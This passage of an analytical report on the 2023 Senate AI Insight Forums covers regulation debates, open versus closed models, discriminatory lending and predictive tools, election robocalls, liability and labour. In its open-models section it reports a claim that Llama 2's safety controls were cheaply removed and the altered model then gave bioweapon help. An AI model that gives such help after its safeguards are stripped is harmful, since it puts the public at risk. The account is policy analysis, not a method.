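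If Raji was right, the distraction argument needs some adjustment, because talk of AI's promised benefits probably took more time away from present harms on September 13 than talk of extinction did. Raji told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be", and that the real test was which voices senators would listen to afterwards.

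### The show of hands

Schumer asked everyone whether government was needed "to play a role in regulating AI". He said afterward that "every single person raised their hands", while people in the room told Bloomberg that nearly everyone did. The question was so easy to agree with that the difference hardly matters. A "role" could be anything from publishing voluntary standards to deciding which models a company may build.

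The circumstances also encouraged agreement. Schumer had already told the guests that government must act, and they were raising their hands in front of their competitors and more than 60 senators, so a chief executive who disagreed would have stood out. The participants may therefore have endorsed more in that room than they would have lobbied for.

The result still had some use. At the second forum Schumer reminded a new group of guests of it, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Miller that it established a baseline, so the discussion could move on to what the rules should be and how they should work. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer called the need for government involvement the biggest takeaway so far. Only a day after wondering aloud about "if at all", Rounds joined Schumer in describing a consensus on the need for oversight, as News From The States' *U.S.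 Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say* reported. Todd Young's support was more guarded. He told Jalonick and O'Brien that he had joined the effort largely to ensure that Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require".

Schumer's question left open who should regulate AI. He said afterwards that some guests wanted a new agency and others preferred existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These proposals are very different because NIST develops standards but has no general power to punish companies that ignore them. Musk told reporters that he could imagine a dedicated AI regulator and thought Congress would probably create one. Rounds suggested a pool of experts whom several agencies could share. Unnamed attendees told The Washington Post that there was some agreement on an international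 body like those that oversee nuclear technology.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Some attendees had proposed licences for the most powerful models, and the week before the forum Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a plan that included licences and an independent oversight office. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, spoke against licences in the room, according to attendees. In his published statement, which The Star quoted, he argued that licensing would raise costs, hurt small companies and open-source developers, and risk "regulatory capture", in which established firms use the rules to keep out competitors.

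Krishna's objection is strong against a licence that every developer would need, but weaker against one that covers only the few companies able to build the largest systems. Even then, those companies would have an interest in how the government wrote the conditions. IBM also had its own interest, because it sold AI to businesses.

IBM instead proposed regulating high-risk uses of AI, not the algorithms themselves, according to a company statement in IT-Online. It also wanted the creators and deployers of AI to be liable for harm, a position a company official repeated in the Daily Tribune (2025). In the 2026 Fox Business interview *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna still praised bank regulators for looking at how a bank uses AI instead of treating the technology separately.

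Bloomberg reported that most of the executives at the forum had urged a focus on uses in one way or another. The choice between regulating uses and regulating development matters more than the show of hands because it affects which dangers a law can reach. Rules on uses suit the harms that Murguía described, since a regulator can examine a lender's model and its effect on applicants. They are poorly suited to the fear that a model could be dangerous before anyone has put it to an approved use, or after someone has stolen it. Rules on development could address that fear but would do little about a crude hiring tool that no licensing scheme would cover.

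The vote also left open whether outside audits should be compulsory. By that week 15 companies had accepted voluntary White House standards that included security testing by third parties, according to Kang. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted their proposed authority to have the power to audit certain systems for harms before it granted a licence. Schumer thought voluntary promises were inadequate, because companies that refused to make them would drag down the rest. But the forum produced no new commitments, including on audits.

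### Open and closed models

The participants disagreed most plainly about open models, which anyone can download. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to a system that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't reliably do any of this once other people have their own copies.

Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the forum that his team had quickly and cheaply removed the safety controls from Llama 2, Meta's open model, and that the altered model had then answered requests for help with a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Two anonymous people described this exchange to The Washington Post, and Meta declined to comment. The Center for Humane Technology has since confirmed part of their account in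 a published discussion, in which Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin recalled criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Harris also said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

Harris claimed that people can strip out the safeguards and that the result is dangerous. Zuckerberg's reported reply dealt only with the second claim, though his published speech did address safeguards. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) said Meta chose its training data with safety in mind, tested its models for weaknesses and worked with cloud companies that added filters to the versions "most people will actually use". But Harris was worried about the few people who would go to the trouble of removing the protections.

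Zuckerberg had a fair point about the danger. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the risk, however alarming its answers look. The added risk depends on whether someone can get further with the model than without it, and an account of the model's answers doesn't establish that. To find that out, testers would have to compare people using the model with people who had only the internet. Zuckerberg's reply also gets weaker as models improve, because a capable assistant, unlike a web page, can explain material and correct mistakes.

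Zuckerberg's other arguments for open models concerned American influence, security and competition. He said the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that it was better for American companies to set the standard the world uses. He argued that open-source software is generally safer because more people can inspect it, find faults and share fixes. He also said open models would give individuals and small businesses access to technology they could not build themselves.

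The security argument is the weakest of these for deliberate misuse. People who run ordinary open-source software usually want its faults fixed, because the faults expose them to attack. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards will not install a fix that restores them. The comparison with ordinary software works better for accidental flaws, such as biased or unreliable answers, which outside researchers can study more easily in an open model.

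Zuckerberg said that Meta were "not zealots" and kept some of their work closed. He promised to reconsider if AI came close to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. This was an important concession that the case for openness depends on what a model can do. But he set the threshold very high, since a model could be useful to someone planning a biological attack long before it was superintelligent.

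Sam Altman, whose company sold access to closed models, took a middle position on open-source releases when he spoke to reporters. He said some were "totally fine" and even great, but there might be future systems that developers should not release that way, and they would need to evaluate models as they went. His position left open who would do the evaluating and what result would stop a release.

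Commercial interest explains much of who took which side. Attendees told Kang that Jack Clark of Anthropic, another developer of closed models, raised security concerns about open ones, as did Gates. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face specialises in open-source AI, took the other side. He told FedScoop that open systems distribute power and that small companies need existing models and datasets to build on because they can't start from scratch. Eric Fanning, who ran the aerospace trade association and had less at stake in the question, also told FedScoop that there were "lots of different philosophies on open versus closed".

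Self-interest doesn't explain everyone's position, though. On October 31 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, released a joint statement rejecting the idea that only tight proprietary control of AI models could protect society. Meta employees signed it, but so did Raji, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, who had no obvious reason to help Meta. Raji was a Mozilla fellow, but she had spent September 13 arguing with the industry. On this issue, several prominent researchers of AI's present harms were closer to Zuckerberg than to Harris.

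The sixth forum, held on November 8 to discuss privacy and liability, returned to the subject of open models. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, had expected other guests to treat open models as a national-security threat and demand a choice between open and closed. He told Miller he was surprised that the discussion was not divisive. Surman accepted that AI posed future security risks but called it a "red herring" to attach them to open source. He suspected that some of the large AI laboratories were using fear for their own benefit. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that closed models carry risks too. He thought the real question was how to release and use open models responsibly.

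Jain's question was more useful to a legislator than the one Harris and Zuckerberg had argued over, because it allowed different rules for different models. But the guest list probably helped keep the discussion calm. Nobody from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or the Center for Humane Technology attended the sixth forum, and the two participants who described the discussion to Miller both saw value in openness. In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group took no side and asked Senate committees to investigate how closed models, fully open models and the options in between differ.

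## The case for acting on present harms: civil-rights advocates and researchers

Only two of the 22 guests at the first forum led civil-rights organisations. On October 17, 2023, a week before the second forum, Human Rights Watch and 86 other groups sent Congress a joint letter about harms AI was already causing. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," they wrote (Human Rights Watch, *US*, 2023). Police had arrested and jailed Americans, the overwhelming majority of them Black, because facial recognition software matched the wrong face. Badly designed systems had kept people from public benefits, and hiring tools had created barriers for disabled people, women, older people and people of colour. The groups also listed fraud using fabricated audio and video, and the energy and water that large language models use.

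The signatories wanted future forums and laws to focus on these harms and to draw on the communities that suffer them. They never mentioned extinction, though they probably had it in mind when they wrote "not theoretical". They didn't propose a particular law. The details came in November, in written statements for the forums on high-impact uses, elections, privacy and transparency. Schumer had listed most of those topics in June, so little of the agenda can be attributed to the letter.

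### Lending, housing and hiring

The fourth forum, on November 1, dealt with AI systems that affect matters such as housing, jobs and medical care. Few senators heard much of it. They were voting on amendments to a spending package that day, and most of the audience were staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023). Jason Oxman, who heads a trade association and spoke at the forum, estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts came at some point.

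*Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* (2023) explains how software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Rice leads the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation. Her account starts in the 1930s, when the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew colour-coded maps of neighbourhoods. The agency marked communities of colour in red, as "hazardous", partly because of who lived there, and could downgrade an area just for being next to one. The Federal Housing Administration then used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure.

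Congress later outlawed housing discrimination, but mainstream banks are still concentrated in mostly white areas, while expensive, lightly regulated lenders are concentrated in poorer areas and communities of colour. A family that can only borrow at a high price is more likely to fall behind on payments. Credit-scoring software has data on the missed payments but not on why the loan cost so much, so the family gets a bad score. Rice wrote that tenant screening, insurance pricing and digital marketing rely on similarly tainted data.

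Rice said discriminatory automated pricing cost Black and Latino mortgage borrowers $765 million a year. That total comes from a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who counted traditional lenders as well as online ones and found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40 percent less. Rice therefore seems to have attributed too much of the cost to software, although the paper supports her basic point that software discriminates too.

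A lender's model can discriminate by race even if it leaves race out. Dominique Harrison (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, blamed proxy variables, which are pieces of information that closely track race because of the country's history of segregation. An address is an obvious example. Harrison also noted that people with little or no credit history struggle to borrow, so some lenders look at "alternative data", meaning information that isn't usually in a credit report. This could bring in borrowers whom the old system shut out, but if the new data track race more closely than the old, the lender could discriminate more.

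Dave Girouard, the head of the AI lending company Upstart, told the same forum that he had founded it to improve access to affordable credit. Harrison's point about alternative data means that she and Girouard could both be right, about different models or even about different borrowers assessed by the same model. Finding out requires testing the model, which is why Rice, who thought the risks were "not insurmountable", asked for discrimination testing and a review for bias at every stage of a system's life rather than a ban. Harrison wanted the United States to explore the European Union's approach, which sets requirements for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight in high-risk systems.

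The evidence on hiring was thinner. Harrison described how an employer might use data to discriminate on purpose, reject someone because of an error in their record, or rely on a model that systematically disfavours a protected group. But she acknowledged that researchers had barely studied discrimination by hiring software, because developers keep their algorithms secret and personnel data are confidential. The lack of research weakens the case for new rules on hiring tools, but it's also a good argument for making companies disclose more.

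Schumer, who hosted the forum, accepted much of this. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he told the guests that unchecked bias could do "very real harms" and that the federal government had to help create guardrails against it.

### Tools that fail for everyone

Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, had a different complaint, about software that predicts what a particular person will do, such as repay a loan, succeed in a job or commit another crime. "It's about do they work for anyone?" he told Miller. Most of this software uses fairly simple statistics and has little in common with ChatGPT.

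His main example was a tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers measured its accuracy at 63 percent, compared with the 76 to 83 percent Epic had originally claimed.

The 63 percent measures how well the tool ranks patients, not the share it got right. In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the tool gave the higher score to the patient who developed it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seth Hain, a senior Epic executive, was also a guest at the fourth forum, but Miller reports no exchange between the two.

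Narayanan thought these failures were partly built into the task. Whether a borrower repays depends on things nobody can know on the day of the loan, so a better model can't fully solve the problem. Tools that predict reoffending score around 70 percent on the same measure, and a simple formula using only a defendant's age and past record does as well. Most defendants these tools rate as high risk for violent crime don't go on to commit one. Narayanan found no peer-reviewed evidence of how well any automated hiring tool performed. Auditors had checked two leading products for bias but had agreed not to examine whether the products worked.

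That last detail is probably the most important for a legislator. A hiring tool that scored applicants at random would treat every racial group equally and pass a bias audit, so it would stay on the market if civil-rights testing were the only check.

Narayanan therefore wanted companies to disclose how well their products perform, and asked policymakers to consider minimum performance standards for the most consequential decisions. He left the numbers to regulators in each sector, which is sensible but postpones the hard decision of where to set them. A weak prediction can still be useful to an insurer that only needs to know which groups of drivers crash more often, but an equally weak prediction would be a poor reason to keep someone in jail.

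He also showed how the company that sells a tool and the customer that uses it can each fail to take responsibility for its errors. Toronto used AI to predict when a public beach was safe for swimming. The water was unsafe on most of the days when the tool rated it safe. The makers had not intended the tool to be used alone, but city officials never questioned its answers. Hospitals used a product from the health company Optum to decide which patients needed extra help, based on how much it predicted each patient would cost. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so a Black patient was less likely to get priority than an equally sick white one. The hospitals blamed Optum, and Optum replied that its product predicted costs accurately, as designed.

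Narayanan thought existing regulators, who know their own industries, could do all of this if Congress gave them the authority and pushed them to act, and he did not ask for a new agency. Surya Mattu, a data engineer and journalist at Princeton, wanted outsiders to have a role too. He urged the senators to consider how journalists and researchers had kept powerful technologies in check, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where both men worked.

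### Clearview in the room

Clearview AI built its facial recognition service from photographs it had collected without people's consent. Miller reports that Hoan Ton-That told the fourth forum how Ukraine had used Clearview's software to identify Russian soldiers and how investigators had used it to track down child predators.

These are serious benefits, but they don't answer the two main objections. The first is that the software makes mistakes, as it did in the wrongful arrests mentioned in the October letter. The second is that, when it works, it lets whoever has it find anyone. Better technology would reduce the mistakes but make this second problem worse.

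Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worried mostly about facial recognition in her statement for the seventh forum on November 29, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*. If anyone with a phone could identify a stranger, she wrote, people would be in danger when they entered a mosque, an abortion clinic or a witness protection programme. A leak would also be permanent, because people can't change their faces. Rudin wanted the government to train and certify everyone with access to a large biometric database. She accepted some uses, including police investigations and border checks, but not mass surveillance.

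Testing can help with errors, and NIST already tests facial recognition algorithms. But using even a perfectly accurate algorithm to identify everyone who walks into a clinic would be unacceptable. Preventing that requires a rule about who may use the technology and for what, which is one reason so many guests brought up privacy law.

### Robocalls and the objection from existing law

At the fifth forum, on November 8, *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (2023) described a case that Hewitt's organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had taken to court. In the weeks before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent 85,000 automated phone calls, largely to Black Americans. The calls falsely warned that anyone who voted by mail would end up in a public database, which police would use to execute warrants, credit card companies to collect debts, and health officials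 to force people to get vaccinated.

Burkman and Wohl spent only $1,000 sending the calls. They targeted historically Black postal areas, paid a Black voice actor a few hundred dollars, and claimed to be calling from a civil-rights group. A federal court ordered them to stop and later ruled that they had broken the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act.

Hewitt argued that AI would make a similar scheme far more effective. Someone could buy a list of Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person and use AI to refine it, instead of picking postal areas. They could clone a community leader's voice, write personalized messages in several languages, and follow up by email and on social media.

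Hewitt's forecast is plausible, but Burkman and Wohl didn't need AI, so their calls are evidence that people try to suppress votes, not that AI has made the problem worse. The present-harms camp was arguing here from how people might misuse more capable technology, as people also do when they argue about catastrophic risks, but Hewitt was predicting a small step from something that had already happened.

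Jennifer Huddleston (2023), in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, told the same forum that AI is a tool and that harm often comes from the person using it. She said that before passing a new law, Congress should ask who is causing the harm and whether an existing law already covers it. She also worried that requiring a warning label on every political advertisement that used AI might cover ads that used it only for automatic captions or a photo filter, and that voters who saw the label everywhere would stop paying attention to it. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, so a rule that restricted it or forced campaigns to add a label could be hard to defend in court.

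Hewitt's own case is awkward for his argument because he won it under laws from 1871 and 1965. Huddleston's argument is consistent with those laws also applying to calls that use a synthetic voice.

Hewitt replied that remedies that arrive after an election are "woefully insufficient". The main ruling in the robocall case came in March 2023, more than two years after the vote. The earlier order to stop the calls could not help anyone who had already heard one and decided not to vote by mail. Hewitt imagined a message on election day claiming that a polling station had lost power and that voting would continue the next day, which would leave too little time for any court to act. He wanted developers to assess their systems for discrimination before and after release, to have a legal duty to make them safe, and to be liable if they failed.

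Huddleston's argument is also much weaker outside elections. It works best when there is a bad actor, and Rice's mortgage lender may not be one. Optum could harm Black patients without anyone there intending to. Anti-discrimination law can still apply in such cases, but the person affected first has to find out what happened, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know software was involved is unlikely to sue. Narayanan pointed to two federal credit laws that help by requiring lenders to explain a refusal, and thought policymakers should use that approach more widely.

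Huddleston had a good point about labels, though, and several people who worried about AI in elections also doubted that labels would do much. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League told Miller that Adobe had sold fake images of the war in Gaza. Adobe had labelled them as synthetic, but the labels didn't prevent harm once people shared the images online. Rudin thought bad actors would easily remove watermarks or never add them. She preferred a law requiring phone companies and social media platforms to disclose where their content came from.

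### Privacy law and liability

The sixth forum met later the same day. Most guests agreed that AI legislation should include privacy rules but disagreed on the details. Chris Lewis, who runs the consumer group Public Knowledge, wanted Congress to revive the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee had passed it overwhelmingly the year before, but it had gone no further. The bill wasn't about AI, but Lewis told Miller it would create basic guardrails because AI systems depend so heavily on personal data. He wanted strong civil-rights protections and limits on how much data companies collect.

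Mark Surman of Mozilla also wanted a general privacy law as soon as possible, without waiting for AI legislation. Zachary Lipton, a researcher and executive at the medical AI company Abridge, distrusted general AI rules and asked for policies aimed at particular applications. His warning about "the curse of generality" is somewhat convincing, since a mortgage model and a chatbot for teenagers have little in common. It is less convincing against a privacy law, because both systems need personal data.

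The liability discussion was largely about Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from being sued over what their users post. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, argued that this protection shouldn't cover generative AI, which creates new material instead of hosting someone else's. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared generative AI to a search engine, since both answer a user's request using other people's information. He wanted Congress to amend the law so that the threat of lawsuits didn't discourage innovation.

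Arnold's reading seems more natural. A search engine that links to a false accusation of fraud passes on what someone else wrote. If a chatbot invents the accusation, there may be no other author to sue. Castro also asked for an amendment, which suggests he didn't think companies could rely on the existing law.

Section 230 doesn't help much with the Optum problem, where several companies are involved and each can blame another. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that one company might assemble the training data, a second build the model and a third turn it into a product. Most guests agreed that liability should fall on whoever was in the best position to prevent the harm. That principle is reasonable, but the Optum case shows how hard it can be to apply. A court could reasonably blame both Optum, which could have checked whether its scores treated equally sick patients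 alike, and the hospitals, which knew they were using predicted costs to decide who needed care.

Sean Domnick, of the trial lawyers' association, wanted people to be able to sue developers and users of AI, because regulators have limited resources and their priorities change with each administration. Trial lawyers make money from such lawsuits, but he was right about the danger of depending on regulators alone. Hewitt, who had no such financial interest, also wanted individuals to be able to defend their rights in court.

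### Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions

Rudin made the most precise proposal of the month. She wanted to forbid "black box" models, whose reasoning people can't follow, in decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless no model that people can understand could match their accuracy. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions.

The proposal depends on the difference between raw and tabular data. Raw data, such as images, sound and text, often need very complicated models. Tabular data are the kind found in a spreadsheet, such as a person's age, income and previous arrests. Rudin argued that for uncertain predictions from tabular data, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as the most complex one. Most of the decisions in Rice's and Narayanan's statements are of this type.

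Her example was 2HELPS2B, which her laboratory developed with neurologists to predict seizures in critically ill patients. A doctor gives points for certain features in measurements of the patient's brain activity, and a short table converts the total into a risk. An algorithm worked out the scoring system from patient data, but a doctor can check every step by hand. After a 2018 competition on loan defaults, researchers built an accurate, understandable model for the same data. The organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations because they didn't think such a model was possible.

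Rudin was just as critical of explanations that people add to a black box afterwards. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she had already argued that this practice could do catastrophic harm. She objects that the explanation comes from a separate method and may not match what the model did. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that their income was too low when the model had mainly relied on something else.

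The rule is attractive because lenders and hospitals would lose almost no accuracy by following it if Rudin is right about tabular data, and the exception lets them use a black box in any particular case where she is wrong. But her statement doesn't settle who has to prove that no understandable model would do, or how hard they have to look for one. A company that preferred secrecy could make a half-hearted attempt to build one and report that it had failed.

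An understandable model can still be unfair or inaccurate. A scorecard that took points off for living in a redlined district would be clear but discriminatory, though a regulator could see the problem and order the lender to remove it. Rudin also wanted public testing, and gave the example of software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. A judge ordered the office to disclose the code, which brought concerns about accuracy to light, and the office eventually stopped using the software.

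### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

None of these proposals depends on catastrophic risks being imaginary, but many advocates believed that talk of extinction was making their work harder. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who wrote in 2023 that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a complaint among researchers of present harms that the other side had "hijacked" the conversation, taking money and regulators' attention. People on the other side dispute any such imbalance. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps are partly caricatures and point out that both support many of the same policies.

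Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

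In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if they came from *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

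The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third. If the distraction argument were true of individual readers, those ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

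In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes some chance results likely, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where ratings rose by 0.11 points, a change well within chance. The result shouldn't be ignored, but it is weak evidence.

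A bigger problem is that these questions let people rate every risk as high. The more modest version of the distraction argument is about senators' time, and senators can't give a lot of time to every risk.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim that talk of extinction draws politicians towards future systems. They point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also argue that attention isn't always fixed, because worry about one kind of AI risk can make people notice others, but they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

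These examples refute the claim that politicians had dropped present harms altogether. They are less useful against the more modest claim that present harms would otherwise have got more attention. Newsom's veto is also weaker evidence than it was, because in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risks.

Neither work shows the effect on legislators. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, and Swoboda and colleagues analysed an argument with a few political examples. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

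The forums offer a little evidence. Five of the nine, the third through the seventh, were mostly about present or near-term harms, and only the eighth was mainly about catastrophe. Even there, Janet Haven (2023), who runs the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to deal with future risks was to address the ways AI was hurting Americans now. But the agenda doesn't show what committee staff worked on afterwards. To find that out, someone would have to compare the committees' hearings, staff time and draft bills before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and separate the statement's influence from that of ChatGPT.

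## The unions' case: jobs, workplace surveillance and control over creative work

The unions at the forums also worried about biased software, but a ban on bias would have addressed only some of their complaints. An employer can treat all workers equally and still use AI to speed up their work, watch them all day or replace them. So the unions wanted the power to bargain over whether and how employers introduced AI.

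Hotel housekeepers, for example, used to get a list of rooms in the morning and clean them in whatever order they thought best. UNITE HERE (2023), the hospitality workers' union, described software that now chooses the order for them. The union asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments. One had to clean 11 rooms on two floors in an order that made her switch floors four times and change wings three more times, with a cart weighing several hundred pounds. Others had to start their shifts with all the rooms that guests had just left, which take the most work. A discrimination test would not have detected these problems if the software treated housekeepers of every race this way.

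UNITE HERE wanted unions and employers to settle such problems at each workplace, because much depended on how managers set up the software. It thought workers should be able to override the software's suggestions. Hiring software raised problems beyond any one hotel, so the union wanted a government agency to certify that the software complied with civil-rights and employment law, and a human to make the final decision.

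### The workforce forum

Schumer began the third forum, on November 1, by comparing AI to globalisation, which had made the country richer but eliminated millions of jobs. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told the guests that Congress had been "far too slow" to help those workers. The first hour was about risks to workers and the second about opportunities. Five of the 15 guests spoke for unions, four came from companies, and the rest came from universities and think tanks.

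Bonnie Castillo, the head of National Nurses United, made the most demanding proposal. Hospitals and developers would have to prove that a tool was safe and effective for the specific patients and staff it would affect before anyone used it. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, stressed that this "goes beyond" bias. Patients would have to consent to the use of AI in their treatment, and nurses would have a legal right to override it. Even these rights were "not sufficient", she wrote, unless nurses could also bargain over the decision to adopt AI. That makes sense, because a nurse who overrides one recommendation may still be working on a ward where software sets the number of nurses.

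Castillo's best evidence concerned a sepsis warning tool, apparently the same Epic product that Arvind Narayanan criticised that afternoon. Independent researchers found that it missed more than 67 percent of cases. At a hospital in Michigan, an AI system for patient handovers failed to pass on basic facts, such as a positive Covid test. Nurses were exposed to the virus as a result, and some patients with weak immune systems ended up on Covid or flu wards. Castillo also cited four deaths that the veterans' health service had linked to errors in electronic health records, but that example has less to do with AI.

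But Castillo also wrote that no AI could ever be tuned well enough to predict the right treatment for an individual patient. If that's true, no hospital could meet her standard for a diagnostic tool, and her proposal would amount to a ban. Requiring each tool to be tested on a hospital's own patients would be easier to defend and would probably have exposed the sepsis tool's failures.

Claude Cummings spoke for the Communications Workers of America, but its secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, signed the written statement. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Salaam (2023) wanted Congress to ban abusive surveillance, limit the data that employers collect and let people appeal an AI system's decision to a human. Employers would also have to treat AI as a "mandatory subject" of bargaining, which under American labour law means they must negotiate over it in good faith but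 don't have to agree.

Many of the union's members work in call centres, where software scores their tone of voice and gives them scripts. Agents reported that the scripts sometimes recommended solutions that broke company policy, so they could face discipline for following them. The union, with Cornell and McMaster universities, had surveyed nearly 3,000 of these members. Most said that automated feedback made their stress worse, but tools that helped with training or finding information were associated with higher job satisfaction. A survey of one union's members can't prove that the software caused these differences, but the positive results make the survey more believable, since the union had no obvious reason to want them.

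Salaam also described how the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot four days after their union election became official. The association soon had to withdraw the chatbot because it gave inappropriate responses. A rule against bias would not have helped those workers either.

The other two unions disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. Lyons (2023), in *Statement of Rachel Lyons*, for the United Food and Commercial Workers, described shops replacing cashiers with self-checkout machines and using scheduling software that removed the quiet moments when workers could rest. The union wanted a minimum number of staff per machine and suggested a tax on AI that destroys jobs. Keyser (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum*, said the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers expected to gain hundreds of thousands of members over the next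 decade because of new federal spending laws. AI also needed data centres, which electricians build. Even so, Keyser asked for stronger bargaining laws to give the union more say over monitoring and automated decisions.

Only about one in ten American workers belonged to a union in 2023, which limited the reach of bargaining. Lyons quoted Maria Crawford, who delivered groceries through an app that set her pay, timed her work and could discipline her. The company classed her as an independent contractor, so she could not legally join a union to negotiate with it. UNITE HERE had won the right to negotiate over technology for more than half of its members, but in several cases only after a strike or the threat of one. It therefore asked Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would change labour law to make it easier to form unions.

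### What the economists expected

Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was the unions' most direct opponent. Atkinson (2023) expected AI to change the labour market gradually, and thought the effects would be manageable if Congress gave displaced workers better help. The next day he published his objections to the other speakers in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023). He argued that automation lowers costs, which raises wages and cuts prices, so people buy more and companies need more workers. He also argued that Americans would still have elevator operators if they had only allowed machines that complement workers.

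Atkinson agreed that employers should involve workers when they introduce AI, but he feared that unions would resist any tool that eliminated jobs. Lyons gave him some grounds for that fear, since her statement included the idea of a minimum number of jobs that each employer must have. Atkinson preferred Swedish unions, which he said fear old technology instead of new. But Swedish unions bargain for most of the country's employees, which may be why new technology worries them less, and his example is therefore at least as useful to the American unions as it is to him.

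Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also thought fears of mass unemployment were "overblown". Strain (2023), in *AI Insights Forum*, pointed out that the unemployment rate had not trended upwards over five decades of personal computers, robots and the internet. About 60 percent of jobs in 2018 had not existed in 1940. He didn't deny that the disruption could be severe. By the mid-2010s, only about a quarter of jobs were in middle-wage occupations, mostly because of computing and robotics. Strain offered principles rather than a programme. He argued that policy should encourage work and smooth the disruption without sacrificing the technology's benefits.

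Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more worried about pay than about the number of jobs. In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (2023), he attributed 50 to 70 percent of the growth in wage inequality between demographic groups to automation. This is compatible with Strain's unemployment figures, because someone who loses a good job and takes a worse one is still employed. Atkinson objected that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when automation was raising productivity fastest. On Acemoglu's account, the difference is that new technology in those decades also created new tasks for workers, while more recent technology has mostly replaced them.

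He thought AI could do the same. For example, an electrician diagnosing a rare fault could consult a system that draws on similar cases. But he didn't expect companies to build enough of these tools on their own, because they were focused on cutting costs and matching human abilities. He wanted federal research money for them, and he wanted the workplace safety agency to regulate surveillance.

Acemoglu also wanted to change the tax system. He calculated that employers and workers together pay 25 to 30 percent in tax on labour, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and computers. Atkinson replied that companies can deduct wages from their taxable income immediately but have to spread the cost of machinery over several years. His reply concerns when a company gets its deduction, while Acemoglu was comparing the total tax on each, which matters more to a company choosing between a worker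 and a machine.

The companies described more modest changes. HRPA, an association of personnel executives, said Mastercard used AI to match its employees to new opportunities. Miller reported that TechNet, a trade group with three members at the forum, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would complement 63 percent of American jobs and leave 30 percent unaffected. The remaining 7 percent amounts to more than ten million jobs.

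### When bargaining would stop working

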